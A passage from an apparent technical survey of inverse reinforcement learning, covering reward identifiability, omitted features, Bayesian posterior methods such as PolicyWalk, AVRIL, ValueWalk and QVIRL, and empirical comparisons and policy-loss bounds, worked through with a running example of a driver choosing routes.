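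Skalse and Abate find the result for the discount factor quite surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Making the reward linear in features changes little in general, though a narrow enough restriction can remove the problem. If only one transition has any reward, for example, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. Their analysis treats rewards as either equivalent or not, so it doesn't measure how much damage a small mistake does. They expect that a nearly correct discount factor or transition model would give nearly correct behaviour.

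### When a relevant feature is missing

Leaving out a feature can distort the weights on those that remain. If the observer of the original ten trips records only whether a route is scenic, the motorway and the back road look identical. The fitted model must put 30% of trips on the scenic road, which requires

exp(w)/(exp(w) + 2) = 0.3

and so w = −0.15. With both features, the weight on scenery was 1.10. The sign changes because scenery mainly competes with the motorway, and the model doesn't know what makes the motorway attractive. More trips would only make the observer more certain of the wrong answer.

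The fitted model also produces worse behaviour. It gives the motorway and the back road a probability of 35% each. If the driver's true weights are (1.79, 1.10), this mixture of routes gets an average reward of 0.96 per trip, compared with 1.40 for the driver.

How much omitting a feature distorts the remaining weights depends on which combinations of features are available. If a scenic motorway were added as a fourth route, the routes would cover every combination of scenery and motorway. The maximum-entropy model would then treat the two features as independent, so leaving out the motorway feature would not change the fitted weight on scenery.

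A missing feature that always accompanies an included one is harder to notice. Suppose the motorway has a toll, and the driver's weights are 2.79 on motorways and −1 on tolls. The observer who ignores tolls still estimates a motorway weight of 1.79 and predicts the trips perfectly. The error appears only when the toll is abolished and the driver uses the motorway more than the observer predicted.

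### Imitation and changed environments

For many purposes, ambiguity about the reward does no harm. Rewards that differ only by scale or shaping have the same optimal policies in the original environment, so a robot repeating the expert's task there can use any of them. The feature-matching guarantee doesn't depend on finding the right weights. Skalse and Abate add that changing the starting states doesn't matter either, provided the observer knew the expert's behaviour in every state.

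The two rewards do lead to different predictions when the transitions change. Suppose a new bridge takes the link road straight to the driver's destination, bypassing the second junction. Under reward A, the link road is now worth 0 in total, and the driver is expected to take it on 14% of trips. Under reward B, it is worth 3, and the expected share is 77%. If A is right, a navigation system that plans with B sends the driver down the link road every time, for a reward of 0 instead of 1.79.

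Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, which Cao and colleagues cite as a reason to look for the actual reward. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that econometric models fitted under one government policy will fail under another, because people change their decisions when the policy changes.

How the observer records the reward also matters. In reward B, the extra 3 came from the potential at the second junction. If the observer had recorded it as a bonus for arriving there, it would have disappeared when the bridge opened, and the predictions would have matched those of reward A. The extra 3 does harm because the observer assigned it to the link road itself. However, a learner that sees only behaviour can't tell which part of a reward is a bonus of this kind. Skalse and Abate conclude that none of the standard models can guarantee transfer to arbitrary new transitions or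 discount factors, even when the model of the expert is correct.

New observations can distinguish reward A from reward B, because the bridge creates the kind of second setting that Cao and colleagues' theorem requires. Of 20 trips made after the bridge opens, about 3 would be expected to use the link road under reward A and about 15 under reward B.

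## Bayesian inference over reward weights

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning estimates the same reward weights from ten of the driver's trips as from 10,000, if the share of trips on each route is the same. A posterior over the weights is much narrower after 10,000 trips, so it also shows how much the observer has learned.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert pursues its reward instead of exploring, and that its policy stays the same over time. The probability of the demonstrations is then a product with one factor per observed action. Each factor is the Boltzmann probability of that action, with α in place of policy matching's β. Bayes's rule gives

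P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) · Π_i [ exp(αQ*(s_i, a_i)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s_i, b)) ]

Ramachandran and Amir absorb the sums in the denominator into a constant, although the sums depend on the reward R through the Q-values. For the driver, this would leave exp(6w₁ + 3w₂), which grows without limit in both weights, so a single scenic trip would count as evidence for an arbitrarily strong preference for scenery. Later papers keep the sums.

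The prior can express different kinds of knowledge about the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows only their range, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero if most states probably have negligible rewards. For a task with a goal, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at the low and high ends, because a few states should have high rewards and the rest low ones. They also built a prior for adventure games that links the rewards of similar states. For example, once the player has the treasure, whether the door is locked hardly affects the reward.

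### The driver's posterior

With α = 1 and a flat prior on both weights, the posterior for the ten trips is

P(w | trips) ∝ exp(6w₁ + 3w₂) / (exp(w₁) + exp(w₂) + 1)^10

It peaks at the maximum-entropy weights, (1.79, 1.10). A normal distribution with the same peak and the same curvature there gives a rough idea of its width. Its covariance matrix is the inverse of ten times the feature covariance matrix:

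[ 1.17, 1.00 ; 1.00, 1.33 ]

The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries, so w₁ is 1.79 ± 1.08 and w₂ is 1.10 ± 1.15. The probability that w₂ is positive is about 0.83, and the probability that w₁ exceeds w₂ is about 0.84. The two weights have a correlation of 0.8 because both compare a route with the back road, which the driver took only once.

This problem is small enough for us to check the approximation. Under the exact posterior, the driver's long-run route shares follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 6, 3 and 1, and the probability that w₂ is positive is 0.875. The exact posterior also has a long tail towards large weights, so its mean, (2.28, 1.50), is well above its peak.

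Unlike the point estimate, these probabilities show how confident the observer can be about the driver's preferences. If the scenic motorway opens, it will be worth w₁ + w₂, so the driver prefers it to the plain motorway exactly when w₂ is positive. After ten trips, the observer can be about 83% confident that it is. After 10,000 trips with the same shares, the standard errors fall to about 0.03 and 0.04, and the observer can be almost certain.

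If the driver had never taken the back road, the posterior under a flat prior would integrate to infinity, so it would not be a probability distribution. A standard normal prior on each weight avoids this, but it affects the answer when there are few trips. For the ten trips, it moves the MAP estimate from (1.79, 1.10) to about (0.88, 0.25) and lowers the probability that w₂ is positive to about 0.65. After 10,000 trips, it changes each estimated weight by only about 0.003.

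### PolicyWalk

Most problems have too many unknown rewards for an exact calculation, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from the posterior with an MCMC algorithm called PolicyWalk. It moves between points on a grid of possible rewards:

1. Start from a random reward vector R on the grid and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.
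2. Pick one of R's neighbours on the grid at random, and call it R′.
3. Compute the Q-values of π under R′.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one π takes, run policy iteration again, starting from π, to find the optimal policy for R′.
5. Move to R′ if its posterior density is at least as high as R's. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two densities, and stay at R if the move fails.
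6. Return to step 2.

Suppose the walk in the driver example is at (1, 1), with a grid spacing of 0.5 and a flat prior. If the proposed next point is (1.5, 1), the posterior density rises by a factor of 1.78, so the walk moves there. If the next proposal is (1.5, 1.5), the density falls to 0.64 of its current value, so the walk moves with probability 0.64. The unknown constant in the posterior cancels from these ratios. In the long run, the walk visits each point in proportion to that point's posterior density, so the average of the visited points estimates the posterior mean.

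Steps 3 and 4 reduce the computation needed for planning. For a fixed policy, the Q-values are a linear function of the reward and are quick to update. A small change in the reward often leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and when it does change, a few steps of policy iteration are usually enough to find the new one. For example, in the two-junction version of the driver's journey, the best turning at the second junction changes only when w₂ crosses zero.

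Ramachandran and Amir also prove that, with N states, the walk comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps. The proof requires a uniform prior on rewards between −R_max and R_max, with R_max shrinking in proportion to 1/N. It also requires the number of observed actions to grow no faster than the number of states, a condition they do not state. Restoring the sums missing from their posterior changes the constants but not the rate.

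They argue that the limit on R_max is not really a restriction, because multiplying all the rewards by a constant after sampling doesn't change the optimal policy. But smaller rewards with the same α describe a much more erratic expert. For the driver's three routes, a limit of 1/3 on each reward would mean that no route could be more than 1.9 times as likely as another, although the driver took the motorway six times as often as the back road. Raising α to compensate would restore the original expert but lose the guarantee. The bound behind the theorem contains a factor e^(2b), where b = 2αN·R_max/(1 − γ). Even with R_max = 1/N, α = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is about 2 × 10^17. With 100 states and R_max = 1, b is 2,000. The theorem is therefore of little use for estimating how long a practical run needs to be.

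### Planning on the posterior mean

An agent that has to act needs one policy, even if it has a whole distribution over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir show that it should average the rewards over the posterior and plan for the average. For a reward that is linear in features, the reason is short. The value of a policy π is w·μ(π), and its average over the posterior is

E[ w·μ(π) ] = E[w]·μ(π)

So the policy that is optimal for the mean weights has the highest expected value. It also has the lowest expected policy loss, because the value of the best policy for the true reward does not depend on π.

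Suppose the posterior gives a probability of 0.6 to weights of (1, 0.8) and 0.4 to (0, 2). The more probable weights favour the motorway, but the mean weights, (0.6, 1.28), favour the scenic road. Always taking the motorway has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 per trip, while always taking the scenic road has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Unlike the most probable weights, the mean reflects how much reward each mistake would lose.

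Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for several ways of combining the losses from different states, but their proof supports only a sum. For a counterexample, take two equally likely rewards, X and Y, and two junctions:

| | Loss under X | Loss under Y |
|---|---|---|
| First junction, left | 0 | 1 |
| First junction, right | 1.2 | 0 |
| Second junction, left | 0 | 1.2 |
| Second junction, right | 1 | 0 |

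Planning on the mean reward picks left and then right, which gives one loss of 1 under either reward, so the vector of losses always has length 1. Going left at both junctions gives no loss under X and a vector of length 1.56 under Y, for a lower average length of 0.78. The theorem therefore fails for the length of the loss vector, but it holds for the summed loss and for value averaged over starting states.

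An agent that only maximises expected value needs only the posterior mean of the weights. The rest of the posterior matters if the agent needs to avoid bad outcomes or choose which demonstrations to ask for next. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) gives medicine as a setting that calls for caution, and points to methods that maximise conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst cases.

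The choice that such caution favours can depend on the reward's baseline, even when the trips leave that baseline undetermined. Under the normal approximation to the flat posterior, the average of w₁ over its worst 10% of cases is −0.10. The back road's reward is fixed at 0, so it is the cautious choice. If the observer had instead fixed the motorway's reward at 0, the cautious choice would be the motorway. Both conventions fit the trips equally well and agree about which route is best on average. Measuring policy loss in the worst cases, instead of return, would remove the dependence on the baseline.

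### Separate choices of likelihood and output

Comparisons of maximum-entropy with Bayesian methods often conflate two differences, one in the likelihood and one in the output. The likelihood can assign probabilities to whole paths, as Ziebart and colleagues' does, or to single actions, as Ramachandran and Amir's does. The output can be a point estimate or a posterior. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a Bayesian method can use either model of the expert, since each supplies a different likelihood. Conversely, maximum likelihood with a Boltzmann policy combines Ramachandran and Amir's single-action likelihood with a point estimate.

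The two likelihoods give the driver different weights only in the two-junction version of the journey. The table shows the weights after ten trips, computed with a flat prior and a normal approximation to the posterior.

| Likelihood | Point estimate | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Whole paths | (1.79, 1.10) | 1.79 ± 1.08 and 1.10 ± 1.15 |
| Single actions | (1.50, 1.10) | 1.50 ± 1.32 and 1.10 ± 1.15 |

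Changing the likelihood moves w₁ by 0.29, which is small compared with either standard error. After 10,000 trips, the standard errors fall to 0.03 and 0.04, and the same difference is more than seven times either one. Neither posterior accounts for this difference, because each assumes its own likelihood is correct.

### Point estimates as MAP estimates

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that many non-Bayesian methods can be written as a search for the highest point of a posterior. They generalise the likelihood to

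P(demonstrations | R) ∝ exp(αf)

where f is any score for how well the reward R fits the demonstrations. Adding the logarithm of the prior gives an objective with a fit term and a preference term, which is the form many earlier methods already had.

| Method | Score f | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for sampled paths | Expert's value minus the optimal value | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same gap, or a penalty on its square | Gaussian |
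| Syed and Schapire's multiplicative weights | Smallest lead over the expert on any feature, for the policy optimal under R | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared loss between the two policies | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | Log-likelihood of the paths | Uniform |

Ramachandran and Amir had already proved a similar result for Ng and Russell's original algorithm, which returns the MAP estimate under a Laplacian prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. The logarithm of a Laplacian density falls in proportion to the absolute value of the reward, which matches the penalty Ng and Russell placed on large rewards.

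The correspondence shows where to add prior knowledge to an existing method, and it lets a single gradient routine handle every row. Choi and Kim ran their routine with the action likelihood, the maximum-entropy likelihood and the policy-matching score. To reduce planning, the routine stores each optimal policy with the set of rewards for which that policy is optimal, and plans again only when the search reaches a reward outside every stored set.

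But most of these scores are not ordinary log-likelihoods, because their exponentials don't add up to 1 over all possible demonstrations for a fixed reward. Consider policy matching with two routes, one trip and α = 1. If the model gives each route a probability of one half, the values of exp(f) for the two possible trips add up to 1.21. If the model is certain of one route, they add up to 1.14. Dividing by the total would turn these values into probabilities, but the total depends on the reward, so the division could change which reward maximizes the score. Of the scores in the table, only maximum entropy's comes from a probability model of the demonstrations.

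The correspondence also does not show that the original researchers held these priors. Maximum-entropy fitting with Boularias and colleagues' tolerances is the MAP estimate under a Laplacian prior proportional to exp(−mε|w|) for each weight, where m is the number of trips. With the tolerances used earlier, mε is 1.5 for ten trips and 50 for 10,000, so the supposed prior narrows as more trips arrive, which a belief held before the first trip could not do.

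Leaving out the loss function also makes the MAP estimate in that row of the table zero weights. Zero weights make the gap between the expert and the best policy zero, and a Gaussian prior centred on zero favours them too. Ratliff and colleagues included the loss in maximum margin planning to avoid this degenerate answer.

A shared peak does not determine the rest of the posterior, and even the peak depends on how the observer parameterizes the unknowns. With a flat prior over weights, the driver's posterior peaks where the predicted shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The same posterior written as a density over shares peaks at 71%, 29% and 0%, but the probability that w₂ is positive does not change.

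### Should the answer be the peak or the mean?

Choi and Kim prefer the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate to the posterior mean. They describe a chain of five states in which one action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the first state. The true rewards are 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the last and 0 in between, so the best policy always tries to move right. The observer sees the optimal action in every state, knows the three middle rewards, and has to infer the other two, which lie between 0 and 1. Planning with the posterior mean gives the wrong action in the first state, while planning with the MAP estimate gives the right action everywhere.

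Their prior favours the MAP estimate because its peak is at the true rewards, (0.1, 1), but its mean is not. The prior is a normal distribution centred on the true rewards, with a standard deviation of 1, and cutting it off at 0 and 1 moves its mean to about (0.47, 0.54). They incorrectly say that the mean is correct because the distribution is centred on the true rewards. With a uniform prior, which has no such peak, the posterior mean still does worse than the MAP estimate and gives the wrong action in two states.

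This does not contradict Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which concerns the loss averaged over the posterior, not the loss under one true reward. The rewards that make the expert's policy optimal form a convex set, so if the posterior lay entirely inside it, its mean would too. In the example, a few noisy observations leave a lot of probability outside that set. An observer who is sure that the expert acted optimally should build this into the likelihood, for instance with a larger α, instead of choosing the MAP estimate.

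### Sampling with less planning

PolicyWalk has to keep track of the optimal policy throughout its walk, which takes a lot of computation when planning is hard. Because demonstrations may cover only a small part of a large state space, Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, concentrate the inference on states similar to those the expert visited. They measure this similarity with a kernel function, according to Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. The restriction loses little when the demonstrations provide almost no information about distant states, but the result depends on the choice of similarity measure.

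*Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) starts by solving the planning problem for a set of sample rewards and recording the behaviour each produces. It then estimates the likelihood of the expert's behaviour under any other reward from nearby examples. The number of planning runs no longer depends on the length of the random walk, but covering the space of rewards with examples becomes difficult as the number of unknown rewards grows.

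Another approach divides the demonstrations into pieces and explains each by a simple reward, such as reaching a subgoal. *Scalable reward learning from demonstration*, by Michini, How and Cutler, modifies such an algorithm so that it never computes an optimal value function and works with continuous states and actions. Its output describes a series of intentions rather than one set of weights for the whole task.

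### Variational inference

Chan and van der Schaar replace sampling with optimisation. Variational inference chooses a convenient family of distributions q(R), such as normal distributions, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. It does so by maximising

E_q[ log P(demonstrations | R) ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This quantity equals the log-probability of the demonstrations, averaged over the prior, minus the divergence of q from the posterior. The first of these is fixed, so raising the total brings q closer to the posterior.

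The first term still requires Q-values for every reward that q might produce. Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, uses two neural networks instead. One gives the mean and variance of the reward in each situation, and the other gives a single set of Q-values. For each observed move from (s, a) to (s′, a′), the training objective adds up

log π_Q(a | s) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ log q( Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) )

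where π_Q is the Boltzmann policy for the Q-values. The last term ties the networks together by requiring the reward implied by the Q-values to be plausible under q. Training needs no planning and no access to the environment, and the reward can be a non-linear function of the state.

Chan and van der Schaar themselves call learning one set of Q-values for a distribution of rewards "theoretically suspect". For example, suppose a second driver splits trips equally between two roads, and each road's reward has a standard normal prior. The difference between the two rewards has a standard deviation of 1.41 before any trips, which falls in the true posterior to about 0.58 after ten trips and 0.02 after 10,000. AVRIL's objective is highest when each reward has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − λ, for any λ below 1. With λ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference is 1 after both ten and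 10,000 trips. If λ is 1 or more, the variance shrinks to zero. The modeller's choice of λ therefore sets the width of the distribution. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing which demonstrations to request.

### Working backwards from Q-values

ValueWalk, the method of Bajgar and colleagues, returns to sampling but walks through possible Q-values instead of possible rewards. Finding Q-values from a reward requires planning, while finding the reward from optimal Q-values takes one application of the Bellman equation:

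r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b)

In the two-junction journey, suppose the walk proposes Q-values of 1.8 for the motorway, 2 for the link road, 1.1 for the scenic road and 0 for the back road. Without discounting, the link road's own reward is 2 − 1.1 = 0.9, and the other three roads' rewards equal their Q-values. The likelihood can then be calculated directly from the Q-values and the prior from the rewards.

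Because the prior is a density over rewards, the method must convert it into a density over Q-values by multiplying it by the determinant of I − γP̄, where P̄ contains the probabilities of moving from each state-action pair to the next under the greedy policy. For example, if a state has one action, which always leads back to the same state, then r = (1 − γ)Q. With γ = 0.9, an interval of Q-values of length 10 corresponds to an interval of rewards of length 1, and the determinant is 0.1. Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting the determinant made little practical difference.

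Replacing the maximum with a smooth average makes all these steps differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method follows the slope of the posterior to propose distant but still probable points, whereas PolicyWalk takes small random steps. Bajgar and colleagues prove that the resulting rewards are valid samples from the reward posterior. For continuous states, they sample the parameters of a Q-function and compute rewards at a chosen set of points, so the result is approximate.

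The method suits problems where every state-action pair has its own reward. It is less suited to problems where the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, because most sets of Q-values imply a reward that no choice of weights can produce. For example, with only the motorway and scenic features, the link road's reward must be 0, but the proposal above made it 0.9. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses ValueWalk when each state has a separate random reward and PolicyWalk when the rewards have more structure.

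### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest method, QVIRL. Like ValueWalk, QVIRL infers Q-values and derives the rewards from them, but it uses variational inference. It fits a joint normal distribution to the optimal Q-values, using a neural network to give each Q-value a mean and a standard deviation, and a kernel to give the correlations between them. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the expert's choices, so the demonstrations may determine the differences between Q-values much better than the values themselves.

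The Bellman equation takes a maximum over actions, but the larger of two normal variables is not normal. QVIRL replaces this maximum with a normal variable that has the same mean and variance, a method that Charles Clark published in 1961. For more than two actions, it applies the method repeatedly, bringing in one action at a time. For example, if two roads have independent standard normal values, the better one has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68. Using 0, the mean of either road, would understate the value of having a choice.

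QVIRL also uses an approximate formula to average the expert's action probabilities over the uncertain Q-values. After ten trips, the scenic road's Q-value at the second junction exceeds the back road's by 1.10 ± 1.15. Ignoring the uncertainty and using 1.10 gives a 75% probability that the expert takes the scenic road, while the formula gives 72%.

Because of this averaging, QVIRL's posterior can fail to narrow when the expert visits the same state many times. Its objective adds the logarithms of the averaged probabilities, whereas standard variational inference averages the logarithms. For the driver who splits trips equally between two roads, the averaged probability is 50% however uncertain the rewards are. The fit term therefore doesn't favour a narrower distribution, and the divergence term keeps the distribution equal to the prior. The standard deviation of the difference is 1.41 after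 ten trips and still 1.41 after 10,000. Bajgar and colleagues report well-calibrated posteriors on small grids, but those tests used 25 observed steps on 64 cells, where repeated visits matter much less.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also learns a distribution over rewards and penalises its divergence from a prior. It replaces the usual log-likelihood with a penalty for violating first-order stochastic dominance, which ranks whole distributions instead of their averages. The width of the learned distribution depends partly on how the modeller scales this penalty, so the width reflects the amount of evidence only if that scale matches a sound model of the expert's choices.

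## Accuracy and computing cost compared

Tests of inverse reinforcement learning mostly measure reward error, policy loss, held-out likelihood or calibration. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another, so the result of a comparison depends partly on which measures the researchers chose.

### What each measure favours

Ramachandran and Amir note that the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error in the reward, while the posterior median minimises the expected absolute error. After the driver's ten trips, with a flat prior, the posterior mean of (2.28, 1.50) has an expected squared error of 3.87, compared with 4.27 for the maximum-entropy weights of (1.79, 1.10). The posterior mean's advantage is small and depends on the prior and the model of the expert being right.

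Maximum entropy without a penalty can do much worse. If the driver's true shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, ten trips have a 35% chance of including none on the back road. In that case, the fitted weights and their error grow without limit unless a prior keeps them finite.

Planning on the posterior mean also minimises the expected policy loss, under the same assumptions. But a method can have zero policy loss even when its estimated weights are far from the true ones.

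Held-out likelihood is the average log-probability that a fitted model gives to demonstrations it has not seen. It doesn't require knowing the true reward, so it can be used with data from real people, such as the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, but it can't distinguish between rewards that predict the same behaviour. The taxi study compared two likelihoods, not a point estimate with a posterior.

It may also fail to distinguish a point estimate from a posterior. For the driver's next trip, the maximum-entropy weights and the flat-prior posterior both give probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. They differ only in their predictions for several trips. The point estimate gives a 35% chance that the next ten trips all avoid the back road, and the posterior gives 47%, because it allows that the driver's true share for that road may be well below 10%.

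A method is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, for example if its 90% intervals contain the true weight in about 90% of problems. A point estimate has no interval to check. The width of the intervals also matters, because returning the prior without using the demonstrations gives perfect calibration when researchers draw the test problems from that prior.

### The first Bayesian test

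Ramachandran and Amir generated random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states and drew the rewards from a Gaussian distribution. They tested two kinds of imperfect expert, one that learned by trial and error but stopped a little short of the best policy and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. For both kinds, PolicyWalk had substantially lower reward error and policy loss than Ng and Russell's algorithm.

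The test favoured PolicyWalk because Ng and Russell's algorithm looks for rewards that make the expert optimal, and neither expert was optimal. It was also demanding, because PolicyWalk used a uniform prior although the true rewards were Gaussian. The test shows the value of allowing for the expert's mistakes. Maximum entropy also allows for them, but Ziebart and colleagues did not publish that method until the following year, so the test did not include it.

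Ramachandran and Amir also checked the posterior itself on a problem with 16 states. They compared posterior samples with the randomly generated rewards that had led to the same expert behavior. The two sets looked very similar.

### Maximum entropy and Bayesian estimates on the same grids

Choi and Kim ran one of the few tests that include both maximum entropy and a posterior mean. They divided grids of 24 by 24 and 32 by 32 cells into regions, with one reward weight per region. Moves failed 30% of the time, and an optimal expert gave ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. Each table entry below shows the reward error, then the policy loss, averaged over ten sets of demonstrations.

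| Method | Prior | 36 weights | 64 weights | 144 weights | 256 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | Uniform | 6.05 / 0.33 | 7.91 / 0.95 | 11.98 / 0.60 | 15.48 / 2.22 |
| Maximum entropy, MAP | Gaussian | 0.83 / 0.19 | 0.76 / 0.43 | 1.22 / 0.44 | 1.53 / 1.29 |
| Action model, MAP | Uniform | 4.45 / 0.13 | 5.68 / 1.63 | 8.46 / 0.57 | 10.50 / 1.34 |
| Action model, MAP | Gaussian | 0.83 / 0.16 | 0.94 / 0.41 | 1.30 / 0.45 | 1.62 / 0.77 |
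| Action model, posterior mean | Uniform | 3.27 / 1.38 | 3.78 / 0.35 | 5.67 / 0.80 | 7.89 / 2.24 |
| Action model, posterior mean | Gaussian | 0.86 / 2.21 | 0.98 / 0.50 | 1.36 / 0.54 | 1.71 / 0.90 |
| Maximum margin planning | Gaussian | 0.85 / 10.74 | 0.83 / 13.58 | 1.26 / 16.32 | 1.61 / 10.59 |

The prior makes the biggest difference. Choi and Kim drew the true weights from a Gaussian prior, and adding that prior to maximum entropy cuts its reward error by a factor of seven to ten and roughly halves its policy loss, although the method still outputs a single weight vector. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean has a lower policy loss than maximum entropy on only one of the four problems.

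Choi and Kim conclude that the MAP estimate was consistently better than the posterior mean on both measures. This holds with the Gaussian prior, but with the uniform prior the posterior mean has the lower reward error on all four problems, and the MAP estimate has the lower policy loss on only three. The Gaussian result is surprising, because the posterior mean should have the lowest expected loss when the prior is right. The sampler may not have run for long enough, ten sets of demonstrations may be too few, or the noisy action model may have fitted the optimal expert badly.

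The reward errors seem to be small because the prior kept the weights small, not because the methods learned much about which regions the expert preferred. Choi and Kim give the variance of the true weights as 0.1, but their results fit a standard deviation of 0.1 much better. With that standard deviation, guessing zero for every weight would give errors of about 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 on the four problems, and the methods with a Gaussian prior did no better than that on the whole. On their largest problem, with 1,024 weights and only 500 observed actions, these methods had reward errors between 3.11 and 3.17, while guessing zero would give 3.2.

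Maximum margin planning produced by far the worst policies despite its small reward error, so a small reward error does not guarantee a good policy. Maximum entropy produced decent policies but had large reward errors. When the expert is optimal, maximum entropy learns larger weights because they make mistakes less likely, and reward error penalises this change of scale.

A second test used a simulated car race with 3,150 states and five features. The expert's reward gave a weight of 1 to reaching the goal and 0.1 to high speed. Both Bayesian estimates gave speed a weight of about 0.3, and their overall reward errors were nearly the same (0.33 for the posterior mean and 0.30 for the MAP estimate). But the policy planned on the posterior mean took an average of 33 steps to reach the goal, compared with 25 for the MAP estimate and 20 for the expert. A slightly higher ratio of speed weight to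 goal weight made it worthwhile to keep driving fast instead of finishing.

### Sampling compared with variational inference

When Bajgar and colleagues introduced ValueWalk, they compared it with PolicyWalk and AVRIL on a 3 by 3 grid. The goal in one corner had a reward of 10, and an unsafe cell on the direct route to it had a reward of −30. After 50 observed steps, the posteriors from the two samplers, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk, did not differ significantly for any of the nine rewards. AVRIL's posterior was much narrower for some cells, and the true rewards of the goal and the unsafe cell were both extremely unlikely under it.

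AVRIL also failed to mark the unsafe cell as worse than most others. The expert never entered that cell, and without a model of the environment, AVRIL could not infer that the expert was taking a detour. A version with a model corrected this. The samplers' posterior also included the possibility that the goal's reward was slightly negative and the other cells' rewards were lower still. Reaching the goal ended the task, so the expert might have been trying to escape the other cells.

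Bajgar and colleagues then compared ValueWalk and AVRIL on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. With 15 demonstrations, both methods came close to the expert's performance, but ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations to do so. On held-out demonstrations of the landing task, AVRIL's average log-probability started at about −10 per action, whereas guessing at random among the four actions would score −1.39. With more demonstrations, ValueWalk's predictions became more accurate and more confident, while AVRIL's tended to become less confident. This suggests that AVRIL overfits when it has few demonstrations, which is when a Bayesian method should help most.

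The other baselines in these tests were two imitation methods that learn a policy directly, so the results don't show whether ValueWalk beats maximum-entropy methods.

### A gap in the evidence

Few, if any, published tests from 2025 and 2026 compare a maximum-entropy method with a full posterior. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, an older paper by Levine, Koltun and Popović, makes a similar comparison. It keeps the maximum-entropy likelihood but replaces the weighted sum of features with a Gaussian process, a flexible prior over functions. People demonstrated driving fast on a simulated motorway except near police cars. The Gaussian process method learned to penalise speeding near the police, while ordinary maximum entropy did not capture this relationship accurately. Because the method learned a single reward function, the improvement came from the prior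 and the more flexible reward, not from reporting uncertainty.

In theory, any advantage of a Bayesian method should fade as demonstrations accumulate, provided both methods use the same likelihood. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for linear rewards, the squared error of an entropy-regularised estimate falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The paper measures this error with the Hessian, so mistakes count only to the extent that they affect behaviour. Standard large-sample theory gives an error of about 2/n for the driver's two weights. That is 0.2 after ten trips and 0.0002 after 10,000, when a reasonable prior has almost no effect.

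### Bounding the policy loss

A posterior can also show how much a policy might lose, which matters before anyone puts a robot to work. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn posterior samples into such a bound:

1. Sample N rewards from the posterior.
2. For each reward, compute the value that the chosen policy loses compared with the best policy for that reward.
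3. Sort the losses and read off a high one, such as the 95th percentile.

In finance, this percentile is called the value at risk. To allow for the limited number of samples, Brown and Niekum use a loss slightly further up the sorted list. With 1,000 samples, the 961st smallest loss is a 95% confidence bound on the 95th percentile. This calculation assumes that the samples are independent, but successive steps of a random walk are not. The sample count N should therefore be the equivalent number of independent samples.

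Suppose a navigation system always sends the driver down the motorway. The posterior from the ten trips, with a flat prior, gives an 85% chance that the motorway is the best route, in which case the loss is zero. The 95th percentile of the loss is 0.42 per trip, but it falls to zero after 10,000 trips with the same shares.

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9-by-9 grids, using policies from Abbeel and Ng's projection method. They compared it with a bound derived from Syed and Schapire's theory.

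| Bound on the policy loss | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of the posterior | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 |

Syed and Schapire's bound would reach 0.94 only with 23,146 demonstrations. All three of its values in the table are uninformative because they exceed the largest possible loss. Brown and Niekum scaled the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1, which limits the difference between two cells' rewards to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can then lose more than 10. The bound falls below 10 only after about 200 demonstrations.

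The posterior bound held in 98% of the tests, but it depends on the prior and the model of the expert, whereas the theoretical bound holds with high probability whatever the true weights are. In these tests, the prior and the distribution of the true weights were both uniform. The posterior bound was often too low when the expert acted at random 20% of the time but Brown and Niekum had configured the method for a nearly perfect expert. Lower settings of the confidence parameter, between 1 and 10, gave accurate bounds.

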